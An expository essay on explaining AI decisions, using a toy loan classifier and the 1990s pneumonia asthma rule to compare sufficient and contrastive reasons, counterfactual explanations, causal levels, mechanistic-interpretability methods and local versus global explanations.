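Critics found cases that meet Hempel and Oppenheim's requirements but explain nothing. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the flagpole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of light, which seems to explain the shadow. But one can also deduce the height from the shadow, and the shadow does not explain why the flagpole is that tall. The philosopher Wesley Salmon added the case of John Jones, a man who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who takes them gets pregnant, so one can deduce that Jones will not, but the pills are not the cause. Salmon concluded that an explanation must cite causes. The flagpole's height can explain the shadow's length because it helps cause it, and the reverse is not true.

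Both problems can arise with the loan classifier. Applicant B was approved without a guarantor, so anyone who knows the formula can deduce that B has a high income, but the approval does not explain the income. The rule *if past default, no guarantor and long employment, refuse* is true and covers A, although employment has no effect on the decision.

The critics also argued that an explanation can do without a law. Michael Scriven thought that if someone's knee hits a desk and tips over an inkwell, citing the knee is enough to explain the spill. Hempel replied that anyone who says the knock "caused" the spill tacitly asserts a law connecting such knocks with such spills. He and Oppenheim had already called a blown tyre an incomplete explanation of why a car overturned, since nobody could have predicted the accident from that fact alone.

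By their standard, "you had no guarantor" is an incomplete explanation of A's refusal, because the bank approves two of the eight possible applicants without one. *Explaining Explanations in AI* is closer to Scriven, arguing that people who ask for explanations of AI systems want everyday explanations, which do not have to appeal to general laws. That seems right for A, but a loan officer who must predict the next decision needs something closer to what Hempel wanted.

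### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, define both kinds of answer for a classifier *f* with yes/no features and a yes/no output. Let *x* be an applicant's actual values, *z* any other possible combination of values, and *S* a set of features. Then

*S is a sufficient reason if f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) for every z*

*S is a contrastive reason if f(z on S, x elsewhere) ≠ f(x) for at least one z*

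If a set of features *S* is a sufficient reason, keeping those features fixed keeps the output the same, whatever values the other features take. If *S* is a contrastive reason, changing only features in *S* can produce the other output. Either kind of reason is *minimal* if it no longer qualifies when any feature is removed. Many papers call minimal sufficient reasons "abductive explanations".

Sufficient reasons are close to explanations in Hempel and Oppenheim's sense. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) starts from their model and requires that no change to the features an explanation leaves out can change the decision. This definition avoids the flagpole problem because it derives outputs from features, never the reverse. Requiring the explanation to be minimal excludes irrelevant features such as A's long employment.

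Requiring a sufficient reason to be minimal does not remove every fact that makes no difference. If birth control pills worked perfectly, taking them would guarantee that a person did not get pregnant. "Takes the pill" would then be a minimal sufficient reason that Jones, a man, did not get pregnant, even though he could stop taking it with no effect.

For applicant A, who has a low income, a past default, no guarantor and long employment, there are 16 sets of features to check. Every sufficient reason must include the guarantor feature, because otherwise we could give A a guarantor and the classifier would approve. That feature is not sufficient by itself, because the classifier would also approve A with a high income and a clean record. Adding either income or default to the set rules this out. Employment never affects the decision. Six of the 16 sets are therefore sufficient, and two of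 those are minimal: {guarantor, income} and {guarantor, default}.

A contrastive reason is a set of features that we can change to reverse the refusal. The minimal ones are {guarantor} and {income, default}, and 10 of the 16 sets contain at least one of them. The numbers of sufficient and contrastive sets add up to 16 because, as Bassan and colleagues point out, a set is sufficient exactly when the features outside it are not a contrastive reason.

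The same method works for the other applicants:

| Applicant | Output | Minimal sufficient reasons | Minimal contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | refuse | {guarantor, income}, {guarantor, default} | {guarantor}, {income, default} |
| B | approve | {income, default} | {income}, {default} |
| C | approve | {guarantor} | {guarantor} |
| High income, no default, guarantor | approve | {guarantor}, {income, default} | {guarantor, income}, {guarantor, default} |

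A's minimal sufficient reasons match the two refusal rules that cover A. A's minimal contrastive reasons are the two causes of the refusal under Miller's informal conditions. No set appears in both lists, so rules and causes give different explanations of A's refusal. But they give the same explanation of C's approval, because having a guarantor is enough for approval and C could be refused only by losing the guarantor.

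### Deriving causes from rules and rules from causes

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that either list determines the other. The minimal contrastive reasons for a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its minimal sufficient reasons, and vice versa. A *hitting set* for a family of sets contains at least one member of each set, and it is minimal if every member is needed.

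We can check this for A. The minimal sufficient reasons are {guarantor, income} and {guarantor, default}. Guarantor is in both, so {guarantor} is a hitting set. Without guarantor, a hitting set needs both income and default, which gives {income, default}. These two hitting sets are the minimal contrastive reasons. In the other direction, a set that hits both {guarantor} and {income, default} must contain guarantor and either income or default, which gives the two sufficient reasons again.

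The result holds because a sufficient reason guarantees the refusal as long as its features keep their values. Reversing the refusal therefore requires changing at least one feature in every sufficient reason. Conversely, if a set includes at least one feature from every sufficient reason, the features outside the set do not contain a complete sufficient reason. They therefore cannot guarantee the refusal, so some change to the features in the set will reverse it.

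Ignatiev and colleagues reached the result using Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis, which concerns contradictions. A's four facts contradict the false statement that the classifier approves A. The sufficient reasons are the smallest groups of these facts that still contradict it, and the contrastive reasons are the smallest groups we could withdraw to remove the contradiction.

According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a feature therefore belongs to some minimal sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some minimal contrastive one. Employment, for example, is in neither list for A. So an auditor who wants to know whether a feature such as sex played any part in a decision can check whichever complete list is easier to obtain. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) illustrates the duality with a list of three rules, in which the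 sufficient reasons for one output are {1, 2} and {3} and the contrastive reasons are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The last row of the table has the same pattern.

The duality applies only to contrastive reasons where the alternative can be any other output. This makes no difference for the loan classifier, because it has only two outputs. But in Miller's arthropod example, the question "why a beetle rather than a fly?" has a particular foil, and the reasons why the program did not answer "fly" need not be hitting sets of the reasons for "beetle". Ignatiev and colleagues adapt their algorithm to find such targeted reasons.

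### Which reason to give

The full list of rules for a single decision can be derived from the full list of causes, and vice versa, so the two lists contain the same information. But a person usually receives only one reason. If the bank tells A only about {guarantor, default}, A cannot work out that removing the default would not help. If it tells A only about {guarantor}, A cannot work out that an applicant with a high income and a clean record does not need a guarantor.

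A complete list of the reasons for a decision is often too long to give. Ignatiev and colleagues computed every minimal reason for the decisions of models that each combined many small decision trees. For 1,000 records of German credit applicants, they found an average of 59.2 sufficient and 66.8 contrastive reasons per decision. For another lending dataset, the averages were only 1.8 and 2.0, few enough that a bank could plausibly give them all to an applicant.

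Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that users may prefer contrastive reasons because these tend to be smaller and often contain a single feature. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) provides some evidence from people, using software agents that choose actions based on representations of beliefs, desires and intentions. The median length of the contrastive explanations did not increase as the full explanations grew. In an experiment, people who received contrastive explanations reported more trust and better understanding. In some scenarios, people who received no explanation were more confident that the system was behaving correctly than people who received a full one. However, participants rated their own understanding, and Baer and colleagues' experiment with heat maps found that such ratings are a poor guide to actual understanding. The results are stronger evidence against long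 explanations than for any particular short explanation.

Another option is to summarise all the reasons. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) describes *formal feature attribution* as one response to the problem of choosing which of many reasons is best to present. This method weights each feature by the share of minimal sufficient reasons that contain it. For A, guarantor gets 1, income and default get 1/2 each, and employment gets 0.

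These numbers match those from Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility, but the two measures can differ. If three judges decide a case by majority and all vote guilty, any two votes are a minimal sufficient reason. Each vote is in two of the three such reasons, so its weight is 2/3, but its responsibility is 1/2, because one other vote would have to change before changing this one could alter the verdict. The *Finite Automata* paper calls formal feature attribution unbiased, which is accurate in the sense that every minimal sufficient reason counts equally. But A could not tell from the weights that income and default would both have to change.

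Miller describes an older proposal, by the philosopher Germund Hesslow, for choosing the reason by comparing two cases. In his account, a cause explains why the first case turned out differently from the second if it meets two conditions. The second case would have turned out like the first if it had also had the cause, and the first case would not have had its outcome without the cause.

The first test resembles a rule that covers the comparison case, and the second is the "but-for" test for a cause. For A, they give the same answers as the earlier comparisons with other applicants. The answer is the lack of a guarantor if we compare A with C, and the combination of a low income and a past default if we compare A with B. These are A's two minimal contrastive reasons, so the choice between them depends on whom A wants to be compared with.

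### Counterfactual explanations

Researchers often choose the reason that requires the smallest change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving people statements such as "your income was £30,000, and with £45,000 you would have received the loan". Such a *counterfactual explanation* gives new values for some of the features that would have changed the output if the other features had stayed the same. A contrastive reason identifies the features but does not have to give their new values.

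Wachter and colleagues wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, without requiring the company to reveal how its model works. To find one, they start with the person's actual features *x* and look for altered features *x′* that minimise

*λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)*

Here *y′* is the desired output and *d* measures the distance between the actual and altered features. The algorithm increases λ until the model's output is close enough to *y′*. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up, over all features *k*,

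*|xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ*

where *MADₖ*, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature *k* typically varies in the data. It is the median distance of people's values from the median value. Suppose an applicant would get a loan with either £15,000 more income or £6,000 more savings. If the median absolute deviation is £10,000 for income and £3,000 for savings, the distances are 1.5 and 2, so the algorithm recommends the higher income, although the savings target is a smaller sum.

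The formula does not work directly for most yes/no features. If fewer than half of applicants have a guarantor, for example, the feature's median absolute deviation is zero, so the formula would divide by zero. A bank would have to choose another weight for a change in this feature, and that choice could determine the advice.

Wachter and colleagues showed how much the distance matters with a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. For one student with a below-average prediction, they asked what would have made it average:

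| Distance measure | Earlier grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| The student's actual values | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Sum of squared differences | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| The same, adjusted for how much each feature varies | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| The formula above | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The first measure requires an impossible grade average because it gives a change of a few points in grades no more weight than the same change in exam scores, which vary far more. The formula requires only a better exam score and leaves the grade average unchanged.

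For two Black students, the counterfactuals combined a higher exam score with being white. This is useless as advice, but it is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warned that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. The duality explains this, because a feature is irrelevant to a decision only if it appears in none of the minimal contrastive reasons, and a single counterfactual corresponds to at most one of them.

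*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that a person who wants to contest a decision needs different counterfactuals from a person who wants a better result next time. The number needed to contest a decision grows exponentially with the number of features that might be illegitimate, so a sufficient set may be hard to produce even though a single counterfactual is easy.

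### Many equally close counterfactuals

Even the phrase "smallest change" has several meanings. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes methods that look for minimal sets of features, methods that change as few features as possible, and methods that minimise a distance. It shows that these methods can give different answers. For A, the minimal sets are {guarantor} and {income, default}. Of these, {guarantor} changes the fewest features. A distance measure could favour either set, depending on how it weighs a guarantor against income and default.

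Once researchers have chosen a distance measure, many counterfactuals may still tie for closest. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) counted the closest counterfactuals for 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, made by models that combine many decision trees. It measured distance by the number of features changed, and treated different new values for the same feature as separate counterfactuals. For the 3,327 predictions where the search finished within five minutes, the number of closest counterfactuals ranged from 1 to 17,697, with a median of 19. A company that gives a customer one of 19 tied counterfactuals cannot justify that choice by distance.

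Their example classifier has the same form as the loan classifier. In the bank's terms, the applicant has a high income, a past default and no guarantor. Either removing the default or adding a guarantor would lead to approval. The two changes are equally close to the applicant's current situation, but adding a guarantor is safer because it is enough whatever happens to the applicant's income, while removing the default is enough only if the income stays high.

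Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva therefore propose explanations that specify what to change and what must stay the same. Any feature the explanation omits is free to vary. Their algorithm first finds a minimal contrastive reason, here {default}, and makes the change. It then looks for a minimal sufficient reason for the *new* output that includes the changed feature, here {income, default}. The other features in that reason, here just income, must stay the same. The explanation combines a cause of the refusal with a rule that guarantees the approval.

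This guarantee can make the explanation much longer. In tests on neural networks, using datasets with an average of 27 features, the median explanation required one change but also listed 17 features that had to stay the same. For the tree models, it required one change and listed seven. Wachter and colleagues' method, as the 2026 study ran it, changed a median of 16 features on the tree models, although its distance formula is meant to favour changing only a few. Applicants might well prefer one change and seven conditions to 16 changes, but a list of 17 conditions is little more useful than being told to keep everything else the same.

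The required change also depends on which model the bank uses. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which two equally accurate models refuse the same loan applicant. The applicant would need £5,000 more income for one model to approve the loan and £15,000 more for the other. Each figure is correct for its own model, so the applicant cannot learn from either how much income a borrower needs to be likely to repay.

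## Does an explanation give causes inside the model or causes in the world?

Miller's definition concerns the cause of a decision, so an explanation of applicant A's refusal can be limited to the bank's classifier. But people who use a model usually care about the outcome it predicts, such as whether a borrower will repay or a patient will live. A feature that causes the model's output may not cause that outcome. For example, a rule from the 1990s pneumonia project linked asthma to a lower risk of death, but asthma did not cause the lower risk.

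### The asthma rule

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models that might help doctors decide which patients could safely recover at home. The data covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 American hospitals, with 46 features each, including age, asthma, blood pressure and chest X-ray findings. About 11% of the patients died. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. For each model, they took the patients with the best predicted chance of survival and counted how many had died.

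When the researchers took about the top 30% of patients, fewer than 1.5% of those patients had died, with every model. Across the range they tested, from 10% to 60%, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. The models included logistic regression, a neural network and a rule learner. The rule learner produced 738 candidate rules and kept between 90 and 427 of them, depending on how heavily the researchers penalised missed deaths.

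Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, report that the project's rule learner found the asthma rule, and they attribute it to the intensive care these patients received. The project's doctors were less certain, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract from the American science association AAAS. They thought the rule was "probably" a true pattern. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, so hospitals had probably admitted most of these patients at once, some perhaps straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The 46 features do not include when a patient first sought help or what treatment followed, so the data could not show how much each mattered.

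The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients, although on one dataset it was better than logistic regression at ranking patients who died above those who survived (AUC 0.86 against 0.77). They assumed that it had also learned the asthma pattern. They could have fixed that, for example by retraining it without the asthma feature, but they could not tell what else needed fixing. If doctors had also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, the network might have recommended sending them home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers only needed to change one weight to fix it.

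People can miss such patterns even in a readable model. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model, which adds up one curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, on the same 14,199 patients. It ranked patients slightly better than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843) and again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns that the original project had not recognised as problems.

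The asthma rule was true of the hospitals' patients and of the models. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who presumably want to know how patients will fare under the care they actually get. Doctors, however, need to know what would happen if they sent a patient home. Cooper and colleagues had data only on inpatients, so they had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) had pointed out the same limitation two years earlier, in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. The assumption was probably false for patients with asthma.

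### The output, the outcome and what a person can change

An explanation of a prediction may answer any of these questions:

| Question | Pneumonia patient with asthma | Applicant A |
|---|---|---|
| What made the model give this output? | The asthma feature lowered the risk score | A has no guarantor, and has a low income and a past default |
| What makes the predicted outcome happen? | The infection, the patient's general health and the treatment | Whatever would make A miss repayments, such as losing a job |
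| What could the person do to change the decision? | Not mention the asthma | Find a guarantor |

The actions in the last row would change the decision without changing the outcome. A patient who hid her asthma would get a higher risk score and a better chance of a hospital bed, but she would be just as ill. Adding a guarantor would get A the loan without making A more likely to repay. If a bank wants applicants to become more reliable borrowers, a correct explanation of its model may lead them to make the wrong changes.

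### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

Judea Pearl, who developed the definition of an actual cause with Halpern, sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. *Association* concerns what tends to occur together. *Intervention* concerns what would happen if someone changed something, and *counterfactuals* concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Each level needs stronger evidence than the one before.

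Suppose, with invented figures, that pneumonia patients die at these rates:

| | Ordinary ward | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Without asthma | 12% | 4% |
| With asthma | 20% | 6% |

Asthma makes death more likely in both places. But if hospitals send 90% of patients with asthma to intensive care, and only 10% of the others, the overall rates are

*P(death | asthma) = 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 20% = 7.4%*

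*P(death | no asthma) = 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 12% = 11.2%*

These are associations, and the hospitals' records are enough to calculate them. A model that uses only asthma to predict death will correctly learn that asthma goes with a lower risk of dying.

A doctor who is deciding where to treat a patient with asthma has a question about intervention, which Pearl writes with a *do*:

*P(death | asthma, do(ordinary ward)) = 20%*

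The table gives the right answer only if hospitals chose the ward without regard to anything else that affects survival. If they kept only the mildest asthma cases on ordinary wards, the true figure would be above 20%. A randomised trial would avoid this problem, but Cooper and colleagues thought a trial comparing home and hospital treatment would be unethical because it would probably send some severely ill patients home.

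Even a perfect trial would not settle every counterfactual, such as whether a patient with asthma who survived in intensive care would have died on an ordinary ward. Of every 100 patients like her, 94 would survive in intensive care and 20 would die on an ordinary ward. If the 6 who die in intensive care would also have died on the ward, then 14 of the 94 survivors, or 15%, would have died there. If all 6 would have survived on the ward, the figure is 20 of the 94, or 21%. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about how the treatment works, such as that intensive care never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

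For a trained model, all three levels are easy, since one can change a patient's asthma from "yes" to "no" and run the model again. The result shows how the model's prediction changes, which may differ from what would happen to the patient. Caruana and colleagues warned against treating such results from their own additive model as facts about patients. Its curves accurately explain its predictions, but they rest on correlations, and the curve for one feature may change if someone retrains the model with a related feature added or removed.

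### Changing one feature at a time

Related features also cause trouble when people act on an explanation. Suppose an applicant to the bank has a low income, no past default, no guarantor and short employment. The loan classifier refuses the application, and would still refuse it if only employment changed from short to long. But if local employers raise pay after five years, and the applicant stays in the job, the higher income will get the loan approved. Long employment then causes the approval in the world, although it is not a cause inside the classifier.

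The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a second bank approves anyone with both a high income and long employment, and refuses an applicant with long employment but a low income. According to a counterfactual explanation, a high income would have been enough for this applicant to be approved. This is true of the model if nothing else changes. But if 80 of every 100 people who move to a high income do so by changing employers, the bank will refuse those 80 again because their employment is now short, and the advice will work for only the other 20.

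To give better advice, the bank would have to know how applicants' income and employment affect each other. Its classifier contains no information about this, and its records may not either.

### Testing causes inside a neural network

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out what algorithm a neural network uses, by studying its internal values. Looking at inputs and outputs is not enough for this. At least two algorithms give the loan classifier's 16 outputs:

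1. Work out whether the applicant is creditworthy (high income and no past default). Approve if creditworthy or a guarantor.
2. Work out whether the applicant has a high income or a guarantor, and whether the applicant has no past default or a guarantor. Approve if both are true.

A researcher can tell the two algorithms apart with an *interchange intervention*, which copies internal values from one run of the network into another. Suppose the researcher thinks a group of neurons represents "creditworthy". The researcher runs the network on applicant C, who has a low income and a guarantor, and records the values of those neurons, then runs the network on A and replaces the values of the same neurons with those from C. If the neurons represent "creditworthy", as in algorithm 1, the network will still refuse A, because C is not creditworthy. If they instead represent the two conditions in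 algorithm 2, the network will approve A, because C's guarantor makes both conditions true.

A simpler algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if it correctly predicts the effects of such interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents this theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that, in practice, researchers who study large networks look for an approximate match. They measure it by *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

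Like a prediction score, this number needs a baseline. For algorithm 1, there are 16 × 16 = 256 ways to copy "creditworthy" from one applicant's run into another's. The copy should change the output only if the receiving applicant has no guarantor and the two applicants differ in creditworthiness, which is true of 48 of the 256 pairs. Neurons with no effect on the output would therefore score 208 out of 256, or 81%.

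### Finding an algorithm in a random network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, tested a small algorithm on the Pythia family of language models. In a typical text, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply the name "Juana". The algorithm's one internal variable records whether the giver was named first or second, and the algorithm outputs the other name. If a researcher replaces the variable's value with the value from a text where the giver was named first, the algorithm outputs "Kristi", and the network should too.

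A network may spread such a variable over many neurons, so the researchers trained an *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts the network's internal values into new ones, some of which stand for the variable. With linear maps, the results were plausible. In a model with 410 million parameters, accuracy approached 100% only at the end of training. This roughly matched the model's own ability to do the task, which first appeared around training step 3,000.

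When the maps were flexible (neural networks of up to eight layers), accuracy was close to 100% at every stage of training, even at the start, when the model's parameters were random. A model with random parameters has not learned to find names, so the algorithm presumably came from the map.

Sutter and colleagues also proved that, under a few assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some map aligns the two perfectly. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input and can still lead to any output. The proof shows only that such a map exists, and researchers may not be able to learn it from limited data. In another experiment, even flexible maps failed to align a network with an algorithm that began by copying its first input, and accuracy stayed around 50%. Sutter and colleagues think those maps were too small.

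Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem, but the test then assumes that networks represent information linearly, and there is evidence that they do not always. An accuracy of 100% therefore means little without a limit on the map and a comparison with a random network.

### Many explanations of the same network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that explanations can conflict even without flexible maps. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to search exhaustively for explanations.

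One strategy starts with a *circuit*, a part of the network that still gives the right outputs when researchers remove the rest. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly, then tried to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR. They found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that match it under interchange interventions. The researchers tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

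The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had exactly one. Networks that learned up to four tasks at once had fewer interpretations, which Méloux and colleagues had expected because such networks have less spare capacity.

Some of this variety is harmless. A circuit that reproduces the outputs by itself resembles a sufficient reason, and A's refusal had two minimal sufficient reasons that did not contradict each other. A network may contain several pathways that could each produce the same outputs, just as Suzy and Billy each threw a rock that could have broken the bottle.

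The conflicting interpretations are harder to dismiss. Suppose a neuron adds two yes/no inputs, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. A researcher can interpret it as OR, by counting anything above 0 as true, or as AND, by counting only 2 as true. Both interpretations fit the neuron's values but imply different algorithms, and the tests do not distinguish between them.

Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ from their tiny networks. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) gives some evidence on this from GPT-2 small, an early language model, using a name-finding task like the one with Juana and Kristi. Mahale ran circuit-finding software with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Mahale then converted each circuit into a standard statement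 about which layers mattered most and how large the circuit was, and 73% of pairs of statements differed. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers.

Part of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and looked only at which layers mattered, 27% of pairs disagreed, versus 38% for random circuits. The software therefore detects something about the network. But the study covers one model and one task, and even there, two competent analysts could easily report contradictory mechanisms.

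### What counts as a mechanistic explanation?

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that explanations are not unique. On a pragmatic view, several explanations are acceptable if each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. For those who want a single explanation, choosing the simplest may not be enough, because this still left more than one in Méloux and colleagues' experiments. They think stricter tests may help, such as requiring researchers to use experiments to justify leaving out any part of the network.

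Ayonrinde and Jaburi proposed stricter standards in two companion papers, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025). A valid explanation must concern the network itself, not a larger system that includes prompts and tools. It must describe something that really exists in the network, show how causes lead to the output, and be falsifiable. Among valid explanations, the most important virtues are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary, which means roughly that changing the details would stop the explanation from working. By these standards, a rule that perfectly imitates a network's outputs does not by itself count as a mechanistic explanation.

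*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) questions the assumption that a network has one natural division into parts. Its example is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal values down into features. The number of features depends on the researchers' settings, and researchers have no principled way to choose between the results. The paper recommends *explanatory pluralism*, the view that different aims call for different explanations. This works well when two explanations describe a network at different levels of detail. It is less helpful for the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the aim and the type of simplification the same.

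*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), from the same French research unit as Méloux and colleagues, also takes a pragmatic view but wants more statistical discipline. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had not corrected for the large number of tests. The paper proposes treating an explanation as an estimate, with an error that depends on which questions it is supposed to answer:

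*error = average gap between the explanation's answers and the network's answers*

If exactly one explanation has the lowest error, the evidence identifies it. If several tie, researchers should report all of them. For a network that computes the loan classifier, algorithms 1 and 2 tie on questions about the 16 outputs alone, but questions about interchange interventions can break the tie. The paper also recommends running the same analysis on a randomised network, which would have exposed the problem with flexible maps. Someone who believes a network has one true algorithm can accept all this, because they also need evidence that rules out the alternatives.

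Whether an explanation needs to identify every cause inside the model depends on what people want to do with it. Finding one circuit through which asthma lowered the neural network's risk scores would have been enough to warn the pneumonia researchers. To remove the effect, they might have had to find every such circuit, because a network with redundant pathways can behave as before when one of them is disabled. Even a complete account of the circuits would not have shown the role of intensive care, which was not among the network's inputs.

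## How does explaining one decision differ from explaining a whole model?

Researchers call an explanation *local* if it explains a single decision, such as refusing applicant A, and *global* if it explains the whole classifier. But they define the two words in at least three ways, so the same explanation can be global under one definition and local under another.

### Three meanings of "local" and "global"

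Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguished global from local interpretability by what a person needs to know. Global interpretability means knowing what patterns are present in general, such as which features govern how galaxies form. Local interpretability means knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as the refusal of one loan application. They expected people to need global interpretability for science and for detecting bias, and local interpretability for justifying a decision. They also suggested that tasks with the same needs might call for similar explanations, even in unrelated fields. For example, a nurse preventing a medical error and a moderator judging a social media post both have to decide quickly about a single case.

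*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes local from global explanations by which inputs they are true for. A local explanation is true for one data point and its neighbours, and a global one is true for most data points in a class, such as most pictures of zebras. The paper also criticises local explanations for not being true of *all* inputs in a class, a much stricter standard that its own method does not meet. Been Kim is an author of both papers and of the earlier definition of interpretability as predictability.

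*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) gives the most demanding definition. It defines a model as globally interpretable if a person can understand its whole logic and follow the reasoning that leads to every possible outcome, and as locally interpretable if a person can understand only the reasons for a specific decision.

Four explanations of the loan classifier show how these definitions come apart:

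| Explanation | What it tells someone | Applicants it covers | Whole logic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A would get the loan with a guarantor | the reason for one decision | A | no |
| C got the loan because the bank approves everyone with a guarantor | the reason for one decision | the 8 with a guarantor | no |
| Most approved applicants have a guarantor | a general pattern | 8 of the 10 approved | no |
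| The full approval formula | the pattern and every reason | all 16 | yes |

The second explanation answers a local question with a rule that covers half of all applicants. The third counts as global under the definitions given by Doshi-Velez and Kim and by Kim and colleagues, but not under the one given by Guidotti and colleagues, because it doesn't let anyone work out why the bank approved B.

Kim and colleagues worried that local explanations of two inputs in the same class may contradict each other and reduce users' trust. This can happen even if both explanations are correct. The bank could truthfully tell B that a high income and a clean record were enough, and tell C that income made no difference. If B and C compared letters, they might suspect a mistake, but the classifier has two routes to approval. A global explanation would restore their trust by showing both routes.

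### Semi-local explanations

Zhang and colleagues place explanations on a scale from local to global, according to how wide a range of inputs each one covers. They call those in between *semi-local*. Their examples include *anchors*, which are if-then rules that cover a group of similar inputs and almost always match the model's output for them. "If guarantor, approve" is an anchor for C because it covers eight applicants and matches C's decision on all of them. "If high income, approve" also covers eight but matches C's decision on only six, which is probably too few.

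The scale is useful, but researchers disagree about where methods belong on it. Zhang and colleagues call a rule semi-local if it holds for an input and its neighbourhood, which is almost exactly what Kim and colleagues call local. Zhang and colleagues also class integrated gradients, which scores how much each pixel contributed to an output, as semi-local, while Kim and colleagues class it as local. Stating the range itself would be clearer, as in "this rule covers 8 of the 16 possible applicants".

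### How much each feature matters

A common type of global explanation ranks features by their importance. For the loan classifier, we can take each of the 16 possible applicants, change one feature, and count how often the decision changes:

| Feature changed | Decisions that change |
|---|---|
| guarantor | 12 of 16 |
| income | 4 of 16 |
| past default | 4 of 16 |
| employment | 0 of 16 |

Having a guarantor matters for every applicant except the four with a high income and no default. Income matters only for the four with no default and no guarantor, and a default matters only for the four with a high income and no guarantor.

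By this measure, having a guarantor is three times as important as income. But B gets the loan with or without one. If the bank explained B's approval by citing its model's most important feature, the explanation would be false.

Like fidelity, the ranking depends on who applies. Suppose that 70 of every 100 actual applicants are like B and 30 are like A. Changing the guarantor feature would then alter only the 30 refusals. Changing income would alter all 70 approvals but none of the refusals, since A's past default would still rule out a loan without a guarantor. Changing past default would also alter 70 decisions. The guarantor feature has therefore fallen from first place to third, although the classifier is the same. A bank that publishes a ranking of features should say which applicants the ranking is based on.

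### Local and global reasons

Bassan and colleagues use the sufficient reasons defined earlier to define the difference between local and global importance precisely. A feature is *necessary* to a decision if every sufficient reason for it includes the feature, and *redundant* if no minimal sufficient reason does. They prove that a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can change the output. The guarantor feature is therefore necessary to 12 of the 16 decisions and redundant for the two versions of B. It is neither for the remaining two applicants, who have a high income, a clean record and a guarantor, because they qualify in two ways.

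They call a feature globally redundant if it is redundant for every input, as employment is. A set of features *S* is a *global sufficient reason* if it is a sufficient reason for every input:

*f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) for every x and every z*

For the loan classifier, the minimal global sufficient reason is {income, default, guarantor}. Bassan and colleagues prove that a model has only one minimal global sufficient reason, whereas the number of minimal sufficient reasons for a single decision can grow exponentially with the number of features. The global one is unique because it must include every feature that could ever change a decision, and it needs no others.

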